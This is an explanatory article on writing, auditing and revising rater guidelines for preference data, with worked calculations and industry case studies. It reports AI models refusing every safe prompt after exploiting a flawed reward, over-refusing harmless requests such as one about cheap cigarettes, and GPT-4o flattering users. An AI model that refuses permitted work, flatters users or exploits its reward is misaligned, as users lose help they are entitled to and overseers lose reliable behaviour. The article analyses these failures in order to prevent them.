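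By a rough estimate from their timings, the guideline-centred method would take less total time than ordinary labelling after about two rule changes. At 60 minutes per 100 sentences, ordinary labelling of 10,000 sentences takes 100 hours, and relabelling them all after a rule change takes another 100. The guideline-centred method takes 250 hours at the start. If annotators use the 12 guidelines equally often, changing one means rereading about 830 sentences, which takes 21 hours. After two rule changes, the totals are 300 hours for ordinary labelling and 292 for the guideline-centred method. The estimate leaves out the time needed to check for sentences recorded under other guidelines that the rewritten one now covers.

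The method is hard to apply to preference comparisons. A table would have to determine the preferred response from the rules that each response satisfies or breaks, and no simple table can express OpenAI's exception for a response that is "much" more helpful and only "slightly" less truthful. Raters would also have to record both their choice and the rule behind it, a combination that Ruggeri and colleagues avoided.

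### Looking for ambiguity without waiting for conflicts

Researchers can find some faults just by reading a draft with a checklist. According to *Thomson* (2026), an earlier analysis of human evaluation guidelines from major language-technology venues found at least one of eight kinds of flaw in 77 per cent of them. These include ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales and edge cases the guidelines don't address.

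A checklist won't reveal readings that the researchers haven't imagined. Pradhan and colleagues therefore paid crowd workers to look for hard cases before labelling began. They showed workers a question such as "Is there a dog in this image?" and asked them to find a picture on the web for which the answer was unclear and add a short tag describing the problem. The researchers then decided how workers should label some of these cases and added the cases to the instructions. New workers labelled a set of images using the expanded instructions.

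One worker submitted a picture of a chihuahua with the tag "toy dog". The researchers had thought the phrase meant a child's toy, and learned that it is also a name for small breeds. Another worker sent a picture of a man, which the researchers took for spam until they recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

In the search stage, 15 workers who couldn't see each other's examples found nine valid ones. Another 15, who could see earlier workers' examples, found 14, but the number that were both distinct and useful rose only from four to five. Workers also needed a sample ambiguous image before they understood what to look for.

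For the labelling stage, the researchers wrote three questions and gave each two possible meanings, which produced six tasks. Nine workers labelled each image, and the researchers compared five sets of instructions. The table shows the percentage of correct labels in four of the tasks.

| What the researchers wanted | No examples | Random examples | Ambiguous images | Tags only | Images and tags |
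|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, not wolves or foxes | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Dogs, wolves and foxes | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| "Fake dogs", meaning similar animals | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| "Toy dogs", meaning children's toys | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |

Ambiguous examples helped most when the researchers wanted something the question didn't suggest, and helped little when the obvious reading was correct. Tags alone worked better than images alone in all six tasks. A picture of one robot dog may leave a worker unsure what it is an example of, whereas the tag names the whole category. Workers also applied what they learned to related cases that their examples didn't cover. In the task that included wolves, examples of robot dogs helped them label stuffed toys.

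The same approach could work for preference data. Before a round starts, raters could write prompts or choose pairs of responses that the draft guidelines don't settle, and give each a short tag such as "corrects the premise but doesn't answer". Nobody in this experiment compared AI responses, and the test set had only 40 images, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

How raters read may be another warning sign. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, showed 300 people pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers blurred all the text except where the reader placed the cursor, so they could record what each person read and in what order. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

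People who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses. They also moved between sections more often, 2.56 times on average compared with 2.42. This difference is about a seventh of a standard deviation, far too small to identify an individual pair as ambiguous. Reading behaviour averaged over hundreds of pairs on the same kind of prompt might point to an unclear rule even where each pair had only one rater, but the experiment didn't test guideline wording.

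De Langis and colleagues also found that people often skipped the ends of responses, especially those they rejected. If the last sentence of a response contains a false claim, two raters might disagree because only one of them read it. People who disagreed did not read a noticeably smaller share of the text overall, so skipping may explain few conflicts. Before rewriting a rule, it is still worth asking raters whether they saw the sentence in question.

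### When raters agree on the wrong reading

An audit of disagreements alone will miss a rule that everyone misreads in the same way. When Pradhan and colleagues wanted wolves and foxes to count as dogs, workers who had seen random examples labelled 98.6 per cent of the clear images correctly but only 41.7 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Even with nine workers per image, the majority was wrong on most of the ambiguous images, so collecting more labels would only have made the wrong answers look more certain.

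High agreement doesn't show that raters understood an instruction as intended. For example, OpenAI told raters to reward epistemic humility. They could all have taken this to mean "prefer the more hesitant answer", and their agreement rate would still have been high. Raters who secretly paste their comparisons into the same chatbot will also tend to agree.

Raters can agree on wrong labels even in the group with the most disagreement. In the invented example, suppose 64 per cent of raters always favour the response that corrects a false premise and 36 per cent always favour the other one. Two randomly chosen raters would then agree 54 per cent of the time (0.64² + 0.36²), although neither is guessing. On about 19 of the 81 agreed pairs, both raters would have chosen the response that loses under the new rule. A researcher who corrected only the disputed pairs would leave those 19 wrong labels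 in the data.

Auditors need to label a random sample of agreed pairs themselves to find misreadings that raters share. If a shared misreading affects 5 per cent of the agreed pairs, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected pair.

A single disagreement is weak evidence of ambiguous wording. Even OpenAI's researchers often disagreed with each other about summaries, so a researcher who checks 60 pairs will probably differ from the raters on several of them even if the guidelines are clear. Several disagreements on the same kind of prompt are stronger evidence, and asking the raters which rule they applied may show that they all misread the same sentence.

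## Revising instructions after the trained model misbehaves

Sometimes each label is sensible on its own, and researchers notice a fault in the guidelines only after training a model on all the labels.

### How a fault gets from the guidelines into the model

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI of how raters fall back on their own biases when instructions are underspecified. Raters were ranking possible responses to users who had written about self-harm, and some favoured responses with the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped anyone in another country.

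If nobody corrects labels like these, the reward model learns to score the hotline number highly, because responses that include it tend to win the comparisons. Training then rewards the assistant for giving the number wherever the user lives, even to someone in Nairobi who can't use it. Mu and colleagues report only the raters' choices, and don't say whether a trained model repeated the mistake.

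A disagreement audit could easily miss this mistake if the raters all live in the United States. Developers can also test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of its training data, but a model that has learned the raters' mistake will pass if the same raters made those comparisons.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a slight preference into a fixed habit. Suppose the assistant can either answer a prompt or refuse it, and every refusal scores Δ points more than every answer. OpenAI's penalty for moving away from the starting model has a strength, β. If training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty, then

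$$\text{odds of refusing after training} = \text{odds before training} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

If an assistant refuses 2 per cent of the time at first and the reward model scores refusals 0.4 points higher, training with a β of 0.05 multiplies the odds of refusing by about 3,000. The assistant then refuses 98 per cent of the time. Yet under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 0.4-point gap corresponds to only a 60 per cent chance that raters prefer the refusal, so a researcher looking at the labels or scores would see a mild preference.

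### The model that refused every safe prompt

Mu and colleagues describe a case of this kind. They needed a model trained on human safety labels to compare with their own method, in which a language model checks responses against written rules. Their raters knew OpenAI's policies and had been labelling similar prompts for several months.

For each prompt, a rater used a model to generate four responses and scored each from 1 to 7. If the user wanted advice on committing a crime, a short, polite refusal scored 7 and a response with forbidden content scored 1. The assistant was supposed to answer safe prompts that touched on the same subjects, such as a request to classify a hateful sentence.

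After the first run of reinforcement learning, the model refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set. It also had a "perfect" safety score, so a team that measured only safety would have thought the training had gone well.

The researchers traced the problem to the responses chosen for raters to score. The instructions called for diverse responses but didn't specify how many of the safe prompts should have a refusal among their four responses. Only a third had one of these bad refusals. Since refusals were the best responses to the dangerous prompts, the data had three times as many good refusals as bad ones.

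A rough calculation shows why that was a problem. The training set included 2,679 safe prompts and 2,679 that called for a firm refusal. A third of the safe prompts (893) plus all the refusal prompts makes 3,572. A reward model that always favoured refusal would have been right on 2,679 of these, or 75 per cent. Always favouring refusal is much easier to learn than telling a dangerous request from one that merely mentions something dangerous.

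Nothing in the paper suggests that the individual scores were wrong. A second rater could have checked every one of them and agreed.

The safety data was also only 1 per cent of the reward model's training data. The rest had no requests for unsafe content, so the reward model probably had to learn when to score refusals highly almost entirely from that 1 per cent. The researchers found that, on safe prompts, it scored refusals nearly as high on average as helpful answers. They write that this made the reward easier to exploit.

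### The repair and the refusals that remained

Rewriting the instructions would have improved only future data. The researchers instead edited the data they already had. For every safe prompt, they replaced one of the less-than-ideal responses with a refusal from a hand-compiled list of about 50. They then trained a second model, which no longer refused everything.

After the repair, bad refusals were about as common as good ones, so a reward model that favoured every refusal would have been right only about half the time. The repair also took little work. Any refusal of a safe prompt is a bad response, so no rater had to judge the added refusals.

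That reasoning depends on knowing which prompts are safe. OpenAI had both human and automatic safety labels for prompts, and people agreed with only 85 per cent of the automatic "safe" labels.

In the researchers' own evaluation, the repaired model answered 84.7 per cent of safe prompts, while a model trained without any safety data answered 98.1 per cent. The repaired model gave no disallowed content in that test, but 6.4 per cent of the other model's responses contained some. The researchers also used XSTest, a public collection of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The repaired model answered 95.5 per cent of these, and the model without safety data answered 99.5 per cent. The measured rate of over-refusal therefore depends a good deal on which safe prompts the researchers try.

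Mu and colleagues don't establish why the repaired model still refused so much. With only 50 refusals spread over 2,679 prompts, each would appear about 54 times. One possibility is that the reward model learned to penalize those particular sentences more than refusals in general. Asking raters to write new refusals for a few hundred safe prompts would have tested this.

### What a weekly audit can catch

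According to Mu and colleagues, OpenAI audited a sample of labels every week while raters were still producing them, to find gaps in the instructions, and gave the raters new instructions if necessary. For instance, the researchers had to specify what they meant by "diverse" and supply clarifying examples throughout the collection.

An auditor who reads labels one at a time could catch the hotline problem if they considered where the user lives. They would probably miss the shortage of refusals, because a safe prompt with four attempts at an answer looks normal. Finding the shortage requires counting, across the whole batch, how often each kind of response appears with each kind of prompt and whether it was rated well or badly. This count would have shown, before any training, that there were three times as many well-rated refusals as badly rated ones.

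Researchers can also test the reward model before they train the assistant. Mu and colleagues did this for their own method by taking sets of responses whose correct order they already knew and counting how often a worse response outscored the ideal one. The same test on safe prompts would probably have revealed the first reward model's flaw, because its scores for refusals and answers were so close. The test takes much less compute than a full training run, but it finds only the failures that somebody thought to include.

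Mu and colleagues note that developers often don't discover a problem until reinforcement learning has finished, and that they may have to discard human data or collect it again, which is slow. Replacing these labels is the main expense of discovering a problem late.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a model trained with underspecified rater instructions might give advice on committing crimes, or it might refuse innocent requests and hedge too much. An early version of GPT-4 wouldn't tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, saying that it didn't help people obtain "illegal or harmful products". A later version suggested discount shops and duty-free, along with a health warning.

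OpenAI writes only that such behaviour "can arise" from underspecified instructions. It doesn't identify the instruction behind the cigarette refusal or describe rewriting the raters' instructions. It added safety prompts to the training and wrote more precise rules, but gave them to GPT-4 itself, as a human-written rubric for classifying responses, instead of to the raters.

### Finding the cause

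It is worth checking whether a guideline caused the failure before rewriting it. Researchers can do this by working forward from the raters to the trained model.

1. Take 50 or so prompts on which the assistant misbehaves and write a better response to each. Ask raters to compare the two under the current guidelines, without telling them which is which. If they tend to choose the bad response, ask which rule led them to it.
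2. If they choose the better response, search the training data for comparisons between responses of these two kinds. If there are very few, the data has a gap in coverage.
3. If there are plenty and the labels are right, have the reward model score both responses. If it favours the bad one, it has learned the wrong lesson from good data.
4. If it ranks them correctly, compare versions of the assistant saved at different points in training. If the reward model's scores keep rising while raters like the responses less, the assistant is over-optimised. It has found unusual responses that score more than they deserve.
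5. If scores and ratings rise together, look for a cause outside the preference data, such as another reward or the example answers used earlier in training.

| Cause | What the researchers would see | Can a rewrite fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Raters misread a rule and choose the bad response | Yes for new labels, but someone has to correct the old ones |
| Policy | Raters correctly follow a clear rule to the bad response | Yes, once the developer has changed the policy |
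| Coverage | Raters choose well, but the data rarely offers them the choice | Partly, by telling raters what to collect; the developer still needs the extra comparisons |
| Reward-model error | The labels are right and the scores are wrong | No; retrain the reward model, perhaps with more data |
| Over-optimisation | Scores rise as raters' opinions fall | No; stop training earlier, strengthen the penalty or compare the newest responses |
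| Another source | The reward model favours good responses, but the assistant still gives bad ones | No; change the other reward or the example answers |

The order of the checks matters because a fault early in the process also causes the later symptoms. In the over-refusal case, the reward model's scores were wrong and the assistant exploited them. Someone who started with step 4 could have blamed the reinforcement learning and strengthened the penalty. The assistant might then have refused less often, but the reward model would still have scored refusals almost as highly as answers.

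Coverage is also a less distinct category than the table implies. In the over-refusal case, the coverage gap came from a sentence missing from the instructions, so the guidelines were also at fault. But better wording about how to score a refusal would not have helped, because raters already knew how to score one.

### When the fault was in another reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday it had seen the problem and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

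OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

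The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the written rules had no obvious gap. But people who press a thumbs-up button haven't been trained on the Model Spec and don't use it, so rewording its rules can't affect their ratings.

Before the release, some expert testers thought the update's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

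The remedies in the post were new tests for sycophancy, more weight for testers' impressions, and a rule that bad behaviour of this kind can block a release. The post doesn't mention new instructions for raters. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more. That could include changing what raters are asked, but the passage is about feedback in general, and its examples are of feedback from users.

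Starting with GPT-5.1 in late 2025, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy" received 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

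To find the cause of the model's habit of using creature words, researchers compared responses to the same task with and without those words, and checked which rewards scored them differently. The reward for being nerdy gave higher scores to responses with the creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined. The habit also grew in responses without the Nerdy personality, by nearly the same proportion as in responses with it.

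OpenAI removed the reward, filtered creature words out of the training data and retired the personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before researchers found the cause, so OpenAI gave its coding tool, Codex, an instruction that suppressed mentions of goblins. The account doesn't mention raters' instructions or explain who or what had judged nerdiness.

Rater guidelines could still matter in a case like this. OpenAI warns that a verbal habit can spread further when developers reuse a model's responses in preference data. If both responses in a pair mention goblins, a rater can't reject the habit by choosing between them. A box for reporting odd features that both responses share would at least let the rater alert a researcher.

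### When the written rule was the problem

Meta is the clearest recent example of a company rewriting instructions for the people who train its models. Journalists prompted the change, rather than an audit. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) carries a Reuters investigation of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Among other things, it allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children.

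Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policies.

More precise wording would not have helped, because the document already gave specific examples of what a chatbot could tell a child. Raters who followed them would have agreed with each other while approving responses that Meta later said it should never have allowed. If the company's policies did prohibit such conversations, the examples contradicted them, and a reviewer comparing the document with the policies should have noticed.

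The Reuters investigation doesn't establish how much these passages shaped the chatbots' behaviour. Earlier news reports had found the chatbots flirting with teenagers, which is consistent with the rules having had an effect, but Meta admitted enforcing its rules inconsistently.

Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* describes the replacement guidelines, which Business Insider obtained and contractors were reportedly using. The guidelines bar romantic roleplay if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one. Chatbots may still discuss child abuse, as long as they don't enable or encourage it.

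OpenAI's mental health work in October 2025 also involved written guides, which it calls taxonomies. These describe sensitive conversations and set out ideal and undesired responses, according to *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* in Becker's Behavioral Health. More than 170 clinicians took part in the wider effort. OpenAI estimated that the updated model broke the taxonomies 65 to 80 per cent less often.

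That estimate is for the whole update, so it can't show how much the written guides contributed. OpenAI also built its new tests around cases that existing models handled badly, and a new model will tend to do somewhat better on such cases by luck alone. The Star (2025) reports that the experts who rated the responses agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

Across these cases, companies mostly changed system prompts, rewards, training data and tests. They may have done so because these caused the failures, but these are also quicker to change than raters' instructions. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by updating its system prompt, which required no new labels. Companies may also revise raters' instructions after a failure without announcing it. Meta's revised guidelines, for example, became public only because Business Insider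 obtained them.

### When a new rule causes the opposite failure

A team that has just seen a bad response will naturally write a rule against that response. Take the hotline number. "Don't give a US hotline number" would fix the problem for a user in Kenya and take away a useful number from a user in Ohio. A better rule might be:

> Prefer a response that gives a number the user can call. If the user's country isn't clear, prefer one that asks, or that explains how to find a local service.

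Revised instructions can also overcorrect for sycophancy. If a new rule tells raters to reward disagreement, the assistant may start to contradict users who are right. Similarly, OpenAI's instruction to reward epistemic humility may have made InstructGPT too hesitant.

The balance of examples can cause overcorrection even if the rule is sound. Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of dangerous to safe prompts while training with their own method and found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. A team that responds to a harmful answer by adding hundreds of dangerous prompts and no safe ones changes that ratio, even if unintentionally.

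The harm from overcorrection depends on how common safe requests are relative to dangerous ones. Suppose a new rule prevents six harmful answers per 100 dangerous requests but causes 13 extra refusals per 100 safe requests on the same subjects. If safe requests are 20 times as common, the assistant refuses 260 more of them for every six harmful answers it avoids. That might be worth it if the harmful answers concern nerve agents, but probably not if they concern cheap cigarettes.

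One protection is to write the permitted cases at the same time as the forbidden ones. Under self-harm, the sample policy that Mu and colleagues used has the assistant decline to describe methods but write a story in which a character dies by suicide. Under criminal advice, the assistant refuses to write malware but answers a question about the history of criminal slang. Raters can see from such pairs where the rule stops, and researchers can use them to check that the training data has both good and bad refusals.

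Meta's response to its scandal shows that it can be hard to judge whether a correction has gone too far. The Decoder reported that Meta updated its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance. Blocking romantic conversations seems a reasonable response to what Reuters found. But a teenager who brings up self-harm may be asking for help, so blocking that conversation could do harm unless the chatbot also directs them to someone who can help.

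Developers can test for overcorrection by measuring ordinary use as well as the failure they meant to fix. OpenAI did this with safety summaries, part of its work on recognising risks that only become clear over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. This is some evidence against overcorrection, but users' preferences are a weak test by themselves, because people also liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A more direct test would be to count refusals on a set of safe prompts about sensitive subjects.

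## Whether labels from different guideline versions can be pooled

After a company rewrites a rule, it still has the labels raters made under the old one. Many of those labels concern prompts the rule doesn't apply to, which is a reason to train on the old and new labels together. In an early OpenAI project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a run, each time on all the labels collected so far. They expected to keep doing this in later work because human data is so expensive that the total would stay small.

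Labels collected before and after a guideline revision can be pooled safely if the revision is a clarification that leaves the earlier labels valid. After a modification, pooling trains the reward model on old labels that are now wrong alongside the new ones.

### What a reward model learns from mixed labels

Suppose a parent asks how much ibuprofen to give a six-year-old. Response A gives a typical dose, while response B first asks what the child weighs. Under version 1 of the guidelines, raters should prefer the more complete answer, and 80 per cent choose A. Under version 2, they should prefer a response that asks for missing information before giving medical advice, and 10 per cent choose A. Of the labels on questions like this, 70 per cent come from version 1 and 30 per cent from version 2.

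The reward model reads the question and the responses but not the guidelines. If nothing in the text shows which version a label came from, the model can only learn the overall share of raters who chose A:

$$q = 0.7 \times 0.80 + 0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.59$$

If *d* is the gap between the two responses' scores and σ(*d*) is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater chooses A, the average penalty on these labels is

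$$L(d) = -q \ln \sigma(d) - (1-q)\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr)$$

The slope of this curve is σ(*d*) − *q*, so the penalty is lowest when the predicted probability equals the pooled share. The fitted gap is therefore the log-odds of that share, which is also how Ouyang and colleagues interpret a difference in scores:

$$d = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{0.59}{0.41} \approx 0.36$$

The version 1 labels alone would have put A ahead by 1.39, and the version 2 labels alone would have put B ahead by 2.20. When the labels are pooled, A still scores higher, so the scores follow the old rule even though the company has replaced it.

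The pooled labels favour A, as the old rule does, until A's share falls to 50 per cent. If version 2 supplies a share *s* of the labels, that happens when 0.8(1 − *s*) + 0.1*s* = 0.5, or when *s* is about 43 per cent. A company with 10,000 old labels on such questions would need 7,500 new ones to reach that point. It would need 60,000 to bring A's share down to 20 per cent, which is still twice the share under version 2.

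Some changes do much less damage. If version 2 had only reduced the preference for A from 80 to 60 per cent, the pooled share would be 74 per cent. The reward model would overestimate A's lead but still rank the responses correctly.

With the same penalty strength as in the earlier refusal example (a β of 0.05), a gap of 0.36 would lead reinforcement learning to raise the odds of an A-type response more than a thousandfold. An assistant that had been equally likely to give a dose or ask about weight would then give the dose about 99.9 per cent of the time.

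So pooling doesn't produce an assistant that compromises between the two versions. If version 2 supplied 40 per cent of the labels, the same assistant would give the dose 83 per cent of the time, but if it supplied 46 per cent, the assistant would give it only 15 per cent of the time. The switch would probably be less abrupt in practice. Ziegler and colleagues found that, on a task with a known reward, their models were still well short of the theoretical optimum after two million training samples.

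Combining several raters' labels by majority vote can make the problem worse. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares Bradley-Terry models trained on the share of raters who chose each response with models trained only on the majority's choice. In the ibuprofen example, majority voting with enough raters would label A the winner of every version 1 pair and B the winner of every version 2 pair. The pooled share for A would rise from 59 to 70 per cent, and the pooled labels would favour A until version 2 supplied half the pairs.

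The same paper tests reward models that predict a spread of scores as well as an average. A wide spread might help a developer find prompts on which two guideline versions conflict, but raters who disagree under a single version would also produce a wide spread.

All these figures apply only if the reward model can't distinguish the guideline versions, and sometimes it can. Suppose the version 1 labels compare responses from an older assistant that began every answer with a disclaimer. The reward model could learn to apply the old rule to responses with disclaimers and the new rule to the rest. Pooling would then do less harm, because the assistant now in training writes more like the newer assistant, so the reward model would tend to apply the new rule to its responses. The developer can check for this by keeping some version 2 comparisons out of the training data and testing the reward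 model on them.

### Evidence from OpenAI and Meta

A project can easily end up with labels that follow conflicting rules, as InstructGPT did. OpenAI had its raters put helpfulness first when labeling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". Using the evaluation order in training would have required some difficult design decisions, which Ouyang and colleagues left for later work. The final raters could therefore mark InstructGPT down for helping with a dangerous request, even though the training labels had rewarded such help.

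InstructGPT's raters made its training labels and final evaluation labels for different purposes, so it isn't an example of pooling. But developers sometimes reuse evaluation labels for training. Ziegler and colleagues added theirs to the reward model's training data, which made sense because every label was expensive and all of them followed the same instructions. Doing the same with InstructGPT's final evaluations would have mixed labels made under two different orders of priority.

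Mu and colleagues come closest to testing old labels directly. In a side experiment, they trained a mid-sized model on OpenAI's outdated safety data, together with the usual helpfulness data. The model refused too many safe requests. They explain that safety data can become outdated as guidelines change to suit more capable models or new kinds of use. They don't say which rules the old data followed or how those rules had changed.

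The result is weaker evidence against old labels than it first seems. The model trained on current human labels also over-refused, so the age of the data may not have been the cause. The experiment shows that a model trained on outdated safety labels can misbehave, but because it didn't mix old safety labels with new ones, it can't show how many new labels would have corrected the model.

Meta's work on Llama 2 offers some evidence for pooling. Meta added public preference datasets, which other organisations had collected for their own purposes, to its own comparisons. It saw no sign that they harmed its reward models, so it kept them. However, the public data included summaries of Reddit posts and answers from web forums, which differ greatly from a conversation with an assistant. A reward model could learn a separate standard for each. Two versions of one company's guidelines usually apply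 to the same kinds of prompt, so the model has much less information about which version a label followed.

Meta was more cautious about its own two sets of guidelines and trained a separate reward model on each. On helpfulness comparisons, the safety model predicted raters' choices 56.2 per cent of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2 per cent. On safety comparisons, their accuracy differed by less than 2 percentage points. Labels made under one set of guidelines can evidently be useful or nearly useless for another, depending on where the two conflict.

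Scores on an absolute scale are harder to pool than comparisons, even if nobody changes the guidelines. Ziegler and colleagues at first asked raters to score texts from 1 to 10. The scores tended to drift during training as raters adjusted to the model's changing output, and good raters used the scale differently from one another. The team switched to asking raters which of four texts was best.

If raters see better summaries over time, a summary that earned an 8 in the first week might earn only a 6 in the tenth. A reward model trained on the pooled scores could then score a mediocre early summary higher than a good late one. When raters compare responses instead, they judge them all in the same sitting, so a general rise in standards affects each response equally. But comparisons don't protect against a new rule that favours one response over another.

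### Labels change even when guidelines don't

A developer has to consider what else was changing before attributing a change in the labels to the guidelines. Meta collected its Llama 2 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, the first with 5,561 comparisons and the last with 249,356. Raters chose the better response and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Over the 14 weeks, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of clear wins fell.

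Meta's explanation is that the assistant had improved, so raters were increasingly choosing between two good responses. Someone who saw only the labels might have guessed that new guidelines had made raters more hesitant. Over the same weeks, Meta also brought in more raters, the existing ones gained experience, and Meta deliberately moved from simple prompts to harder ones. The average response also grew from 159 to 259 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

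More near-ties also make a reward model look worse. Meta's helpfulness model predicted 80.7 per cent of raters' choices when one response was significantly better, but only 54.7 per cent when it was negligibly better. On a test set split equally between these two kinds of pairs, the model would score about 68 per cent. If near-ties rose to four in five pairs, it would score about 60 per cent. A developer who had just issued new guidelines could easily mistake that 8-point drop for a conflict between the guideline versions.

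A new rule takes over more quickly when batches grow, but it can still take a while. If Meta had reversed a rule just before the twelfth batch, labels under the new rule would have made up 34 per cent of the total after the thirteenth batch and 45 per cent after the fourteenth. If the affected prompts were spread evenly and raters responded as in the ibuprofen example, the old rule would have prevailed until the last batch arrived.

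The mix of items in a batch may also affect labels. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, had two annotators judge whether uses of "rather than" in research papers were annoying. The annotators found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying. For the second batch, the researchers mostly needed labels for 2026 papers, but they kept some 2019 examples, citing earlier research showing that annotators may apply a category more or less readily depending on how common it is in the sample. By the same reasoning, as an assistant's responses become safer, raters might start calling milder responses unsafe even though the rule hasn't changed.

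Annotators also score similar items inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks in two public preference datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator scored. It reports that inconsistencies, defined as score differences of at least 15 points, are common in both. Some of these differences may be justified, since similar prompts aren't identical. Still, a developer who has raters relabel old comparisons should expect some labels to change whatever the guidelines say.

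The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift in annotators' labels as a common source of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. A calibration task can show that labels have drifted, but to tell whether new guidelines caused the drift, the developer also needs to know how much the labels would have changed without them.

### Measuring the change with an anchor set

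An anchor set is a fixed set of comparisons that raters label again under each new version of the guidelines. The prompts and responses stay the same, so any change in the labels can't come from a better assistant or harder prompts. To measure raters' ordinary inconsistency, the developer also needs a matched set, drawn at random from the same old comparisons, that raters label again under the old version.

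In this invented example, the developer draws an anchor set and a matched set, each with 400 comparisons, from its version 1 data. One group of raters relabels the anchor set under version 2, and another relabels the matched set under version 1. Neither group sees the original labels.

| Comparisons | Labels changed under version 2 | Labels changed under version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 50 of 80 | 10 of 80 |
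| All others | 38 of 320 | 38 of 320 |
| Total | 88 of 400 (22%) | 48 of 400 (12%) |

Under version 2, 22 per cent of the old labels changed, but more than half of those changes would probably have happened anyway. The new guidelines account for the other 10 points, with a standard error of 2.6, so their true effect is probably between 5 and 15 points. Without the matched set, the developer might have concluded that all the changed labels were originally wrong.

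The 10-point difference slightly understates how many labels the new version should reverse, because raters also slip on those comparisons. Someone who should now choose the other response may carelessly repeat the old label. Suppose the new version reverses the right answer for a share *f* of the comparisons, and relabelling goes astray 12 per cent of the time on all of them. Then

$$0.22 = 0.88f + 0.12(1-f)$$

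which gives an *f* of about 13 per cent. If the developer has 50,000 old labels, roughly 6,600 of them conflict with version 2. The naive estimate would have been 11,000.

In the table, labels outside medicine changed equally often under both guideline versions, so the old ones are probably safe to keep. If raters are merely inconsistent, about as many medical labels should move towards the cautious response as away from it, so if 46 of the 50 moved towards it, the new rule is the most likely cause.

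The results of relabelling depend a good deal on who does it. Two of InstructGPT's raters would disagree on about 27 per cent of pairs under the same instructions. If the original raters relabel one set and new raters relabel the other, the comparison measures the difference between the raters as well as between the guidelines. The developer should assign raters to versions at random before releasing version 2, because raters who have read the new rule may still apply it when labelling under version 1.

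Raters should also see the anchor comparisons in their normal queue, ideally some weeks after any previous viewing, though they may still recognise them. In Ziegler and colleagues' project, the responses in Scale's gold tasks came from the original model, so raters could tell these tasks from real ones once training had changed the model's writing. Raters who recognise an anchor comparison may take unusual care over it, and so seem more consistent than they normally are.

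Another weakness of an old anchor set is that it contains only old kinds of response. For example, a new rule about image generation would change no labels in a set collected before the assistant could make images. The developer can add some recent comparisons each round and have separate groups of raters label them under the old and new guidelines. This measures how the revision affects labels on current responses, though it doesn't show how many of the older labels are wrong.

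In the example, 400 comparisons in each set are enough because the effect is large. Smaller effects take many more comparisons to detect. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 12 to 15 per cent, the developer would need about 2,000 in each set.

The nearest published equivalent is *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which re-annotated human-verified preferences using several methods and measured how often each method agreed with the original labels. It reported objective and subjective preferences separately, which would be sensible for an anchor set too, since raters are likely to be less consistent on subjective comparisons. However, it compared annotation methods rather than guideline versions.

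### What to do with the old labels

Suppose the developer in the example has 50,000 version 1 labels, of which 10,000 are on medical questions. It could discard the old labels, relabel the affected ones, give the old ones less weight, or include each label's guideline version as an input to the reward model.

| Remedy | Extra labels needed | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Discard all the old labels | 50,000 to restore the dataset to its former size | The old labels aren't worth keeping, even on prompts the change doesn't affect |
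| Relabel affected items | 10,000 | Someone can find the affected items |
| Down-weight old labels | None | Old labels are less reliable, but still useful on average |
| Train with the version as an input | None, if the new round covers the changed rule well | The developer recorded the version, and the reward model learns what it means |

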